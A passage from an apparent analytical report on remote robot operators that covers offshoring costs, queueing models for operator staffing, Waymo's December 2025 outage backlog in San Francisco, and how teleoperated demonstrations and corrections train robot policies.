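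Suppose a household wants 40 hours of chores a month and NEO does all of them under direct control, taking three times as long as a person would, so the operator works 120 hours. If the operator is American and costs $30 an hour, the monthly bill is $4,099 including the robot's rent, or about $102 for each hour of chores. With an operator abroad at $6 an hour, the bill is $1,219, or about $30 an hour, close to the price of a cleaner in many American cities. A company whose home robot depended on operators for long would therefore have a strong incentive to hire them overseas. However, customers might object to a stranger in another country seeing into their homes, and the added signal delay would probably make the chores take even longer.

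### Why excavator drivers stay in the same country

BuilderX, a Beijing company that makes remote controls for construction machinery, has demonstrated that a driver in Poland can operate an excavator in Beijing, but none of its customers employs drivers abroad. Polish drivers earn more than Chinese ones, so this arrangement would raise wage costs. Having drivers in China operate excavators in Poland would lower them, but the cost of the machine would still be an obstacle.

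An excavator costs its owner money whether the driver sits in the cab or in an office, so its hourly cost, *c*, belongs on both sides of the earlier comparison between remote and on-site work. With *r*, *v* and *w* as before, hiring abroad pays only when

*r* × (*v* + *c*) < *w* + *c*

If an excavator costs $40 an hour and an experienced remote driver takes 25% longer than a driver on site, what the owner can pay the remote driver depends on the local wage. If the driver on site costs $10 an hour, as one in China might, the owner would break even only if the remote driver worked for nothing. If the driver on site costs $45 an hour, as in a rich country, the owner can pay a remote driver up to $28. But Yamauchi and colleagues found that first-time remote drivers took 2.2 times as long, and at that speed even an unpaid one would be too expensive.

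Site owners have other reasons to want drivers nearby. A driver needs to know the ground, talk to the people working near the machine, and answer for an accident that could kill one of them. Mines and similar sites buy remote control mainly to get drivers away from dust and falling rock, and an office a few kilometres away protects them as well as one overseas. A nearby office also lets owners keep their current drivers.

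Service work can stay in one country for similar reasons. Skilled staff of the airline ANA at Kansai airport, near Osaka, now use robots to guide passengers through check-in at other Japanese airports, according to Japan Today's *ANA launches inter-airport remote passenger support via telepresence robots* (2026). This lets ANA make more use of experienced employees who already know its procedures and speak the language.

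### The debate over offshored physical work

Richard Baldwin, an economist at the IMD business school, predicted in *The Great Convergence* (2016) that remotely controlled robots would let people sell manual work across borders. In one of his examples, people in Manila control robots that clean hotel rooms in Oslo. Cheap shipping had let rich countries import goods, and cheap communication had let their companies run factories abroad. Robots would remove the remaining barrier, the need for workers to be present to provide most services. In *The Globotics Upheaval* (2019), he expected "telemigrants" to compete for office jobs as well.

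Baldwin named the right city, Manila, but the Philippines still has few remote robot operators. The store operators and Waymo's assistants there total perhaps 210 people, while the country's outsourcing industry employs about 1.9 million, according to People Matters' *Generative AI puts Philippines BPO jobs under pressure*. There may be others nobody has counted. An economist quoted in Newsbytes.PH's *PH needs better data to track workers behind AI boom, says economist* (2026) says the country lacks the labour statistics to identify people who support the AI industry. Still, much less labour crosses the border than Baldwin imagined, because the robots that are good enough to sell do most of the work themselves. His hotel needs a cleaner's full working hours from Manila, while a store in Tokyo needs a fifth of one operator's time.

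Mark Graham, who studies digital work at the Oxford Internet Institute, is more worried about the workers' bargaining power. He describes a "planetary labour market" in which an online employer can look for workers almost anywhere, while each worker is tied to the wages and living costs of one place. Somebody elsewhere will usually do the job for less, which puts pressure on wages. Close monitoring, which is easy when all the work passes through a computer, further weakens the workers' bargaining power.

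The pay in Manila fits this argument fairly well. Astro's operators need a degree and learn to control a robot, but earn about the same as call-centre agents. Jose Mari Lanuza of the Sigla Research Center, a Manila think tank, told Rest of World that technology firms were "in a race to the bottom" for cheap labour. Generative AI is now putting call-centre jobs under pressure, which could leave more people competing to become operators. The operators in Manila are somewhat protected from competition in Africa and Latin America, because the longer network delay from there makes it much harder to control a robot in Tokyo directly. Waymo's assistants lack this protection because people can give advice from anywhere with a decent connection.

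Monitoring is just as close in the United States. May Mobility records its assistants' screens throughout their shifts in Michigan, and managers watch them work. Waymo measures its assistants' accuracy and speed, and immediately suspends their certification after a mistake. Some of this monitoring benefits passengers. Someone operating a robot in a shop poses less danger, but the company has another reason to record every movement, which is to train the robots.

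The strongest argument for these jobs is safety. An operator in an air-conditioned office doesn't lift crates in a refrigerated room or breathe dust in a mine, although some operators in Manila get sick from the headsets. Pay is a weaker argument. Metro Manila's minimum wage was 695 pesos a day in late 2025, or 15,000 to 18,000 pesos a month, depending on the number of working days. Astro advertises pay 10 to 30% above that, but the range in Rest of World's report is roughly the minimum wage.

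The comparison also changes if the alternative is to emigrate. Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023) presents not having to relocate to Japan as an advantage of Astro's model for Filipinos. A full-time job at Tokyo's minimum wage pays about $1,400 a month, more than four times an operator's wage. Much of the difference would go to living costs in Tokyo, and many people would rather stay with their families. But Japan admits few foreign workers, so most of the operators could not take a shop job in Tokyo even if they preferred it.

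Lionel Robert, a robotics professor at the University of Michigan, expects people to remain part of such work, but he told Rest of World that workers are going from losing a job to a machine to "becoming the watcher of the machine". For Astro's 60 employees, continued work depends on whether Telexistence adds stores faster than its robots learn to pick up cans without an operator.

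## How many robots one operator can serve

A person who controls a robot directly can serve only one at a time, yet Astro Robotics looks after more than 300 store robots with about 60 operators working in shifts. The number of robots each operator can serve depends on how often the robots request help, how long each request takes to handle, and how long a robot can wait when several request help at once.

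### Neglect time and interaction time

Computer scientists at Brigham Young University in Utah turned the first two of these into a formula. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the time a robot stays useful without attention its *neglect time*, *NT*. The *interaction effort*, *IE*, is roughly the time an operator needs to get it going again. The fan-out is then

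*FO* = *NT* / *IE* + 1

A robot that works alone for nine minutes (its neglect time) and then needs one minute of help has a fan-out of 10, because the operator can help it while nine others work. Under direct control the neglect time is close to zero, so the fan-out is 1. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) used the same idea to work out how much time a robot leaves its operator for other robots or tasks. A high fan-out doesn't guarantee much output, since an engineer can raise the neglect time by slowing the robot down.

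People also leave robots alone for less time than they could. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, first measured how long simulated robots could run before they got stuck, and found that this overestimated the neglect time in actual use. Users turned robots away from dead ends early, and set short goals because they didn't trust the robots with long ones. Olsen and Wood also expected each interaction to take longer as the number of robots grows. The operator has to pick a robot, recall what it was doing and find a solution before giving a command, and giving the command takes only a small part of the time.

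Researchers still use the formula to choose fleet sizes. In preliminary tests for *FleetScape* (2026), a system for supervising inspection drones, taking manual control took 38 seconds and replanning a route took 51. The formula gave about 10 drones per operator, so the team ran its study with 5, 10 and 15. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured robots learning to handle objects such as a computer mouse and a test tube. In runs of 17 to 41 minutes, a robot needed 21 to 45 seconds of an operator's time. One operator with ten such robots would be busy 8.5 to 31% of the time, depending on the task.

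An operator can serve far fewer robots if they have to watch them continuously. A team led by Coventry University found that one person can safely monitor up to five self-driving vehicles (Moran, 2025, *How many autonomous vehicles can one person monitor?*). Waymo has about 43 cars for each assistant on duty because its assistants only answer requests.

### Robots in a queue

The fan-out formula uses averages, so it doesn't show how long robots wait when several need the operator at once. *Reverse to Advance* warns that its percentages don't limit how many robots can call at the same moment. Call centres have the same problem, and their managers estimate waiting times with a formula by Agner Krarup Erlang, a Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century.

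Let *N* be the number of operators and *A* the workload, which is the number of calls per minute times the average length of a call in minutes. A workload of 8 would keep eight operators busy without a break. The *Erlang C* formula gives the probability that a new call has to wait:

*P* = *X* / (*S* + *X*)

*X* = (*A*ᴺ / *N*!) × *N* / (*N* − *A*)

*S* = the sum of *A*ᵏ / *k*! for *k* from 0 to *N* − 1

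*S* covers the cases where at least one operator is free, and *X* covers those where all are busy. If a call takes *s* minutes on average, the average wait is *P* × *s* / (*N* − *A*) minutes. The formula works only if *A* is smaller than *N*. Otherwise the queue grows for as long as calls keep coming at that rate.

The table applies it to calls that last a minute on average. In every row, the operators are busy 80% of the time.

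| Operators | Calls per hour | Calls that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 80% | 4 min |
| 2 | 96 | 71% | 1 min 47 s |
| 10 | 480 | 41% | 12 s |
| 100 | 4,800 | 2% | under 0.1 s |

Erlang C assumes a fleet so large that the robots already waiting barely reduce the number of new calls, so it overstates the wait for a small fleet. If one operator served 48 robots that each worked for an average of an hour between calls, the wait would be about two and a half minutes instead of the four minutes given by Erlang C.

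Waiting robots also cost money. In the first row, an average of 3.2 robots are in the queue at any moment. At $4 an hour per robot, the earlier figure for a humanoid that works three shifts, they waste about $13 an hour. A second operator for the same 48 calls would cost $6 an hour and cut the average queue to 0.15 robots. The company would save money even though each operator would be idle 60% of the time, so the highest possible fan-out is rarely the cheapest. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) describes the same trade-off for remotely driven trucks, where having fewer drivers per truck reduces the wage bill but leaves waiting trucks blocking the loading docks.

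### Staffing the Tokyo stores

A busy store restocks about 1,000 drinks a day. If its robot needs help with 4% of them, it calls an operator 40 times a day, and 300 such robots call 12,000 times. At an assumed minute per call, that is 200 hours of work a day. Sixty people on 40-hour weeks provide about 343 hours a day, which puts an average of 14 on duty around the clock, busy 58% of the time. By Erlang's formula, only about 5% of calls would have to wait, typically for about ten seconds. But calls probably don't arrive evenly. If they came at twice the average rate for an hour, 14 operators could not keep up, and the queue would grow until the hour was over.

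Staffing would be much tighter if each operator really handles "up to 50 robots at once", as Outsource Accelerator reports. Fifty robots would need help 2,000 times a day, or once every 43 seconds. With one operator on duty at a time, working without pause, the operator could keep up only if interventions averaged less than 43 seconds, including the time to put on the headset and understand the scene. At the 2% failure rate that NVIDIA's older figure implies, the limit would be 86 seconds.

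The reports don't make clear whether the 4% is a share of drinks or of time. If it is a share of time, one person can serve at most 25 robots. Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs* adds that interventions happen about 50 times in an eight-hour shift and last up to five minutes each. If that means 50 per operator, the workforce's roughly 43 daily shifts include about 2,100 interventions, or seven per robot. That is only 0.7% of 1,000 drinks, so the 4% is probably not a share of drinks. It may be a share of the robots' working time, including time spent waiting for help.

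An average of 50 robots per operator is unlikely under any of these readings. Dividing 300 robots by 14 operators on duty gives about 21 each. Perhaps an operator has 50 robots on the screen during quiet hours.

### Labour cost per robot-hour

Dividing the operator's hourly cost by the fan-out gives the hourly operator cost per robot. The table uses three hourly costs from earlier in the report: the upper end of the reported Manila wage, the $6 assumed for an overseas operator with equipment and supervision, and the $30 assumed for an American one.

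| Operator's hourly cost | Direct control | Fan-out 10 | Fan-out 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.82 | $1.82 | $0.18 | $0.04 |
| $6 | $6.00 | $0.60 | $0.12 |
| $30 | $30.00 | $3.00 | $0.60 |

Under direct control, hiring the $6 operator instead of the American saves $24 for every hour a robot works. At a fan-out of 50, it saves 48 cents per robot-hour, much less than the hourly cost of the robot itself. For 300 robots running day and night, the saving still comes to about $1.3 million a year.

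### The San Francisco power outage

Erlang's formula assumes that robots request help independently of one another. When the same event makes them all need help, spare staff who easily cover random peaks may be far too few.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog. Cars stood at intersections waiting for answers, and Waymo eventually suspended its service.

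*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that officials at a city hearing in March 2026 cited Waymo's own count of 1,593 stoppages, each lasting at least two minutes. The company told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars had entered the affected area between noon and 11 pm, so some must have stopped repeatedly. A city dispatcher also spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency services. Since July 2026, state law has required companies to answer such hotlines within 30 seconds. The county's transportation authority reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation (SFCTA, 2026).

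The average workload seems too small to explain this. If each of the 7,000 crossings had taken a minute of an assistant's time, spread evenly over eleven hours, they would have kept about 11 assistants busy. Waymo had about 70 on duty worldwide two months later. The requests must have come in bursts or taken much longer than usual, or few assistants were free to answer them. Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, told the hearing that the cars coped at first, but that requests overloaded the system as the outage continued into the evening. Waymo has not published the length of the queue, and its representatives declined to give the ratio of operators to cars.

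The backlog probably also led to more requests for help. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant can't get a car at the back of such a line moving until someone frees the one at the front, and the cars behind may call again while they wait. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

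*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) calculates how many operators are needed when calls arrive in large batches. The analysis was designed for a system that sends many simulated versions of one car's problem to many operators at once, but it also applies to an outage, when many robots need help at the same time. When independent calls become more frequent, their random fluctuations partly cancel, so a company needs proportionally fewer spare operators. Calls in a batch arrive together, so there is no such saving, and a batch ten times as large needs about ten times the staff for the same reliability.

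No company could afford that for the largest events. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, cites an estimate that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States if each car needed five minutes of help every 397 hours. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston alone at any moment, and an event that stopped them all would produce almost eight requests for every operator in the country.

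Reducing robots' requests for help is cheaper than adding operators. After the outage, Waymo began sending its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also told the hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company would not say how many people it had added. Store robots could face a similar surge in requests if a drink maker changed the shape of a popular bottle and the arms began dropping it in every store. Shelves would stay empty for longer, but the delay would not hold up an ambulance.

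### Sharing operators between customers

The queueing table also shows why companies might use a broker such as Aktoria to share operators. If ten companies each had one operator who was busy 80% of the time, their robots would wait four minutes on average. If the companies shared the same ten operators, the average wait would fall to 12 seconds. They could also employ fewer operators if they accepted a wait longer than 12 seconds.

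Customers in different time zones add to the saving. A shop may need extra help for only two hours around lunchtime, but an operator works an eight-hour shift. A broker can fill the other six hours with calls from places where lunch is earlier or later. Signal delay limits how far away those places can be when operators control the robots directly. A shared pool of operators can also absorb a surge in calls from one customer, unless the cause is software that all customers use.

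This assumes that any operator can take any call. An operator who moves from a shelf-stocking arm to a delivery robot has to remember different controls, habits and standards for a finished task. Olsen and Wood expected switching to take longer the more the robots' situations vary. Splitting the ten shared operators into five pairs, each trained on one kind of robot, raises the average wait from 12 seconds to 1 minute 47 seconds.

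Sending calls to people who barely know the robot would avoid the split, but their mistakes also take up time. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), experts guided a robot away from places where it was likely to fail. Novices stepped in early, and they often sent it the wrong way, which led to slow recoveries and unnecessary detours. A broker will therefore find it easiest to pool customers who use the same model of robot for similar work. For a robot with only a few units in service, the broker would have to train several people who would seldom get a call, and the customer might do as well to employ its own operators.

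## How operators' demonstrations train robots

Operators could record demonstrations while they wait for a robot to need help, and some companies employ operators only to record them. Fernando Flores, a "robot puppeteer" at Encord, a San Francisco startup that sells robot training data, spends all day pouring coffee with a pair of robot arms. He steers the arms to lift the pot, fill a mug and put the pot back. Then he checks for spills, empties the mug into the pot by hand and starts again, according to the Los Angeles Times.

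### From a recording to a policy

While the operator works, a computer logs the camera images, the robot's joint positions and the operator's commands many times a second. If coffee spills, Flores deletes the recording. He also occasionally moves the mug and rearranges the counter so that the robot doesn't learn to pour in only one spot.

Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, describes how training then reduces the difference between the policy's predictions and the operator's commands. For *n* recorded moments, the quantity to reduce is typically

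*L* = (1 / *n*) × Σ ‖π(*o*ᵢ) − *a*ᵢ‖²

Here *o*ᵢ stands for the sensor readings at moment *i*, *a*ᵢ for the operator's command, and π(*o*ᵢ) for the policy's prediction. This is *behavioural cloning*, the simplest kind of imitation learning.

Minimizing squared error works poorly when a task can be done well in several ways. If half the operators reach round a cup on the left and half on the right, the prediction with the smallest average error is a path through the middle, and the robot knocks the cup over. Newer methods, such as diffusion policies, avoid this by generating one of the plausible movements instead of their average.

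### Compounding error

A policy with a small average error can still fail at a long task. Suppose it moves the coffee pot a centimetre too far to the left. The recordings contain few images of a pot in that position, so the next command is less reliable and may move the pot even further from the positions in the recordings. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell of Carnegie Mellon University showed that the total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

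A simple version of their argument assumes that the policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each of *T* steps, and never recovers from one. A mistake at the first step spoils all *T* steps, and one at the last step spoils only that step. The expected number of spoiled steps is then at most

ε × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) ≈ ½ × ε × *T*²

A policy that recovered immediately from each mistake would lose only ε × *T* steps on average, where ε is the chance of a mistake at each step and *T* is the number of steps in the task. At one mistake per 10,000 steps, a policy that never recovers loses an average of about half a step in a 100-step task and about 50 steps in a 1,000-step task.

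Real policies usually do better than this worst case. Operators make small slips and correct them, and the policy can learn from those corrections. Many policies also predict a batch of movements at once, which leaves fewer decisions to get wrong. But when Flores deletes a recording of a spill, he removes examples of how the scene looks after something has gone wrong. Companies can collect such examples by having operators correct the policy while it works.

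### From phones to pooled datasets

Researchers first tried to get demonstrations cheaply from many people. RoboTurk, the phone-controlled system from 2018, required only an iPhone and a web browser. The phone vibrated when the simulated arm touched something. In a test by Mandlekar and colleagues, eight students took an average of 90 seconds to sort objects with the phone, 79 seconds with a virtual-reality controller, 113 with a 3D mouse and 151 with a keyboard. The difference between the phone and the virtual-reality controller could be due to chance.

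Remote contractors then recorded 137.5 hours of data, including more than 2,200 successful demonstrations. That is an average of almost four minutes of data per success, for tasks that should take two minutes at most, so slow or failed attempts probably took up much of the time.

ALOHA (2023) made demonstrations on real robots cheaper, at about $20,000 per station. The operator moves two small arms by hand and two larger arms copy them, much as in Goertz's laboratory. Its developers, Tony Zhao and colleagues, reported that after about ten minutes of demonstrations, the robot succeeded 80 to 90% of the time on tasks such as slotting a battery into place.

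Other groups recorded or pooled data on a larger scale. Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanScale*, list the main collections.

| Dataset | Hours | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| DROID | 350 | 50 people over 12 months, in 564 scenes |
| Open X-Embodiment | about 2,000–3,000 | 60 pooled datasets, 22 kinds of robot |
| AgiBot World | 2,976 | 100 robots, 217 tasks |
| Physical Intelligence's first model, π₀ | over 10,000 | the company's own robots, not public |

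DROID's collectors each averaged only seven hours of data in a year. All public robot data totals about 20,000 hours, roughly what ten people work in a year. Gasgoo's *Tech Giants Turn to “Crowdsourced Data Collection” to Train Robots* (2026) estimates that the world has a few hundred thousand hours of good data from real robots.

### COBALT: 7,510 demonstrations in simulation

*COBALT* (Agarwal, Gandhi and colleagues, May 2026) repeated the RoboTurk idea with far more people and both Android phones and iPhones. More than 50 beginners in nine countries recorded 6,746 demonstrations in five days. Another 764 from a user study bring the dataset to 7,510 demonstrations, or 51 hours.

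All of this was in simulation. The team also had experts record 98 demonstrations of lifting an object with a real arm, and the policy trained on them succeeded in 13 of 25 attempts (52%). Policies for the simulated lifting task succeeded 84 to 100% of the time, but they were trained on several times as many demonstrations.

In the user study, twelve people each tried two of four devices. They averaged 26 seconds per task with a virtual-reality headset, 30 with a phone, 31 with a 3D mouse and 46 with a keyboard. Phone users had to restart least often (29%, against 42% with the headset) and positioned the gripper most accurately. A company therefore doesn't need to send its operators special equipment, at least for simple one-armed tasks.

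Six of the twelve people first completed a training course, in which they moved the gripper to targets and traced lines of decreasing thickness. They then worked faster and restarted less often than the six who had no training. Agarwal and colleagues report very strong statistical significance, but they seem to have treated every demonstration as independent. With only six people in each group, some of the difference could be due to talent.

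Before training the policies, the team discarded the half of the demonstrations with the longest arm paths. The table shows each task's average length, calculated from the dataset's totals, and the success rate of the best of four training methods.

| Task | Average length | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | 6 s | 100% |
| Pour | 17 s | 68% |
| Stack | 19 s | 60% |
| Cleanup | 24 s | 94% |
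| Assembly | 26 s | 50% |
| Kitchen | 48 s | 12% |

The longest task has by far the worst result, as expected if errors compound. But cleanup takes longer than stacking and has a much better result, so task length explains only part of the difference.

### Centres full of operators

By the end of 2025, China had more than 40 state-backed centres where people record demonstrations on real robots, 24 of them in full operation, according to eWeek's *China Opens ‘Robot Schools’ to Prepare Humanoids for Work, Home Tasks*. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, lists training centres among the main users of the 12,800 humanoids the country produced in 2025. At a Shanghai startup's centre, hundreds of young workers spend their days wearing virtual-reality headsets and exoskeletons, according to SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots*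 (2026).

A centre in Wuhan employs 40 trainers with an average age of just over 20. They produce more than 20,000 usable pieces of data a day, according to People's Daily's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026). That is more than 500 per trainer, or about one a minute in an eight-hour shift, so each piece is probably one attempt at a very short task.

Zhang (2026) reports in *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* that Beijing's main centre has more than 150 robots on nearly 6,000 square metres. The centre has delivered almost 30,000 hours of data to customers, ten times as much as AgiBot World contains, and aims to build a dataset of a million hours. But robot makers interviewed for Yicai Global's *China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* say the quality of purchased data varies. One of them, Zhang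 Yufeng of Unbounded Dynamics, says collection centres lack the complexity of real factories and shops.

Some companies look for that complexity in customers' homes. A man in Beijing paid 149 yuan, about $22, for a three-hour visit by a humanoid from X Square Robot, Rest of World reports. The robot took an hour to fold about three pieces of clothing, while a human housekeeper did most of the chores.

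In California, Encord has built a replica of an American home, where operators open refrigerators, whisk liquids and sort silverware. It has also built a replica server rack, where an operator plugs cables into penny-sized sockets all day, because companies want robots that can help build AI data centres. Encord charges up to $1,000 for an hour of data.

Recording also gives companies a reason to employ operators abroad. People in Boston, Mexico and the Philippines control Tutor Intelligence's 100 robot arms in Watertown, Massachusetts, and only ten of the company's remote operators are in Boston. A signal in optical fibre takes at least 135 milliseconds to travel from Boston to Manila and back, a delay that slows the work but doesn't prevent it. Encord plans a centre in Hayward for operators who will help robots at work, and may later move those jobs to cheaper places.

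Figures on operators' pay are scarce. Live in the Future, a website, assumes $6 an hour in China and $30 in the United States.

### The cost of a usable hour

Let *p* be the number of people each robot occupies, *w* their hourly wage, *c* the hourly cost of the robot, *u* the share of the time spent recording, and *k* the share of the recordings that the company keeps. An hour of usable data then costs

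(*p* × *w* + *c*) / (*u* × *k*)

In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), teleoperation took two people and yielded about 14 minutes of demonstrations per person-hour. Each robot-hour therefore yielded about 28 minutes, so *u* is about 0.47. A $20,000 station that lasts 4,000 working hours costs $5 an hour. For *k*, reviewers marked half of Telexistence's block-picking recordings as noisy, and COBALT's team discarded half of its demonstrations. The third row of the table assumes that an operator abroad controls the robot and a helper in the United States resets the scene.

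| Workers | None rejected | Half rejected | Three-quarters rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two in China at $6 | $36 | $73 | $146 |
| Two in the US at $30 | $139 | $279 | $557 |
| Operator abroad at $6, helper in the US at $30 | $88 | $176 | $351 |

These costs leave out rent, engineers, labelling and profit, which probably explain much of the gap between the American figures and Encord's top price. Hiring the operator abroad saves 37%, much less than the 80% difference in wages, because someone on site still has to put the objects back. An American company would save more, 75%, if it could keep all of its recordings instead of a quarter of them.

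### Handheld grippers

Robot makers can avoid most of these costs if their robots can learn from people who do the task without a robot. In *Universal Manipulation Interface*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2024) had people do tasks wherever they liked, using a handheld gripper fitted with a camera. Software reconstructs the gripper's path, which a robot arm can follow. Chinese companies now advertise such work for about 20 yuan ($3) an hour or 200 yuan a day, according to The Standard's *Chinas embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data*.

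The method is faster as well as cheaper. In *HumanoidUMI* (2026), people recorded about 2.2 times as many valid runs in ten minutes without a robot as they did by teleoperating a humanoid, on two tasks that needed no walking. On a task that involved walking and delivering coffee, a beginner recorded 61 valid runs without the robot and one by teleoperation.

*HiFi-UMI* (2026) tested whether such recordings can replace demonstrations altogether. Simple AI, which makes the recording device, trained three models for the same tasks, once with its handheld data and once with teleoperated data, and ran them on the same robot. One model's success rate was 2.5 percentage points lower with handheld data than with teleoperated data, another's was 3.1 points higher and the third's was 0.6 points lower. The test favoured teleoperation, because only the teleoperated data was recorded in the test room.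 With about 160 attempts for each version, the test could have missed a real difference of up to about ten points. Simple AI kept about 96% of its recordings.

Demonstrations recorded with a handheld device suit robots with the same kind of gripper. *EgoLive* (2026) notes that most of these devices fit one particular robot design, so a company that changes its robot's hand may have to record new demonstrations.

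### Cameras on ordinary workers

Head-mounted cameras let people record demonstrations with their own hands. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* reports that an hour of work yields 45 minutes of video. People also finish each task sooner than a robot does, so an hour of work produces 214 attempts, compared with 38 by teleoperation. If workers earn $3 an hour, an hour of video costs $4 in wages. Micro1, a California company, pays about $15 an hour for filmed chores in more than 50 countries, according to Humanoid.guide's *Gig Workforce Emerges to Train Humanoid Robots*. At that rate, an hour of video costs $20 in wages.

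Employers can also film work they already pay for. Hadid and Khandekar report that factory workers in India are being asked to wear cameras on the job (*These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs*, 2026). Thousands now do, and many fear surveillance and job loss, according to DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026).

Ma and colleagues compared this kind of video with robot data in *pretraining*, the broad first round of training that precedes a shorter one for a particular robot. They pretrained one model on 5,000 hours of video from head cameras and another on 5,000 hours of robot data, then trained both on the same 1,500 teleoperated demonstrations of 15 tasks. The two models predicted the robot's actions about equally well on those tasks. On 25 new tasks, the video-pretrained model's error was 20% lower, and adding more robot data had hardly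 helped the other model. One likely reason is that the video was more varied. A hundred hours of it contained about 45,000 separate actions, compared with about 8,000 in a hundred hours of robot data.

That result is about predicting movements, which is easier than making them. The paper's summary also reports much higher success rates on a real robot, but only compared with a model that had no such pretraining. Ma and colleagues didn't report real-world trials of the model trained on robot data, so they haven't shown that video beats teleoperation on a real robot.

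Video can't fully replace robot data in this method, because a camera doesn't record the commands a robot needs. *SiMDex* (2026) added the same human video to different amounts of robot data. The video raised the success rate by 6.8 percentage points with about three hours of robot data, and by 17.3 points with about six. A policy may need a certain amount of robot data before it can make good use of video, although this comparison rests on few trials.

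### Simulation

Simulation saves the most human time. In *Real2Sem2Real* (2026), an operator needed about 48 seconds per demonstration, so 150 demonstrations took two hours. With simulation, a person spent one minute filming the task once and scanning the scene. Software then reconstructed the objects, varied them and generated 2,000 simulated runs. The whole process took two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

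This works best with rigid objects on a table. Cloth, liquids and jammed screws are much harder to simulate accurately. People also have to build the simulated worlds, and Agarwal and colleagues expect the supply of varied, realistic ones to become the next bottleneck.

### How much teleoperated data robots will need

Few leading groups publish everything they train on, but those that do mix sources. Toyota Research Institute used 468 hours of its own robot data and 32 hours from handheld grippers, according to *Twenty Thousand Hours Without a Robot*. The same article says Figure, a California humanoid maker, used only human video to teach its robot to respond to commands such as "go to the fridge", which takes no dexterity. Generalist, a startup with offices in Boston and California, relies on handheld devices. An employee told The Robot Report that the company collected two to 80 hours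 of data per task for a recent demonstration of many tasks.

AgiBot built a centre with 100 robots to record the 2,976 hours of AgiBot World, but its subsidiary Maniformer now says it has collected over a million hours without robots. JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, plans to collect 10 million hours in two years, partly from people who wear cameras while they do chores or pick kiwifruit. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told Rest of World that the idea behind such projects is not crazy, "just very unproven", and he has the same doubt about teleoperated data.

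Collecting JD.com's 10 million hours through teleoperation would take about 21,000 people two years if companies rejected half the recordings. At the Chinese cost of $73 an hour, the total would be $730 million. Pay for the same amount of human video would be about $40 million, so companies have a strong reason to pretrain on video if it works even roughly as well.

The second round of training needs far fewer operators. Ma and colleagues used 100 demonstrations per task. If an operator recorded 38 demonstrations an hour and half were rejected, a thousand simple tasks would take about 5,300 hours, or fewer than three people working for a year. Longer tasks, new robot designs and unfamiliar workplaces would add to that, as would making the robots more reliable. Ma and colleagues' video-trained policy succeeded in 92.5% of attempts with familiar objects. At that rate, a store robot trying to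 shelve 1,000 drinks a day would fail 75 times.

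## How interventions shrink the human share of the work

If a store robot handles 1,000 drinks a day and fails with 75 of them, its operators have 75 chances a day to show it what to do instead. Each correction starts from a situation that the robot itself caused, and ordinary demonstrations contain few such situations. Most of the recent methods for improving robots after installation build on these corrections. By late 2026, one research team had robots continue to improve without corrections.

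### Why a correction is worth more than another demonstration

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy for compounding error called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Record an expert doing the task and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it reaches, including the bad ones.
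3. Have the expert give the right action for each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the policy that does best in tests.

With plain imitation, the total error can grow with the square of the task's length. DAgger makes the growth linear. If a task has *T* steps and each costs at most 1 when it goes wrong, then with enough rounds and enough data in each,

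cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + *u* × ε′ × *T* + a constant

Here ε′ is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected, and *u* is the most steps that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the earlier example of a 1,000-step task with one mistake per 10,000 steps, a policy that never recovered lost about 50 steps. With DAgger and *u* = 5, the part of the loss that grows with the task's length is half a step.

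The benefit depends on mistakes being reversible. An operator can stand a fallen can up again, so *u* is small. But if the robot smashes a bottle, nobody can undo the mistake, so *u* may be as large as *T*, and the limit again grows with the square of the task's length. In practice, ε′ also tends to be higher than the error rate on ordinary demonstrations, because the collection now includes awkward situations.

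*SOP* (2026), a study by the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, compared the two kinds of data on real robots restocking groceries. Adding 80 hours of demonstrations raised a policy's success rate from about 57% to 61%. The rate rose to 80% when the robots instead worked for three hours while people corrected them and a central computer kept retraining the policy. The team's smaller experiments used up to four robots, so those three hours probably amounted to no more than 12 robot-hours. The gain per hour was therefore about forty times the gain from demonstrations. This ratio is very rough, since the small gain from demonstrations could be due to chance, and the policy also learned from stretches in which nobody corrected it.

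### Who decides when to take over

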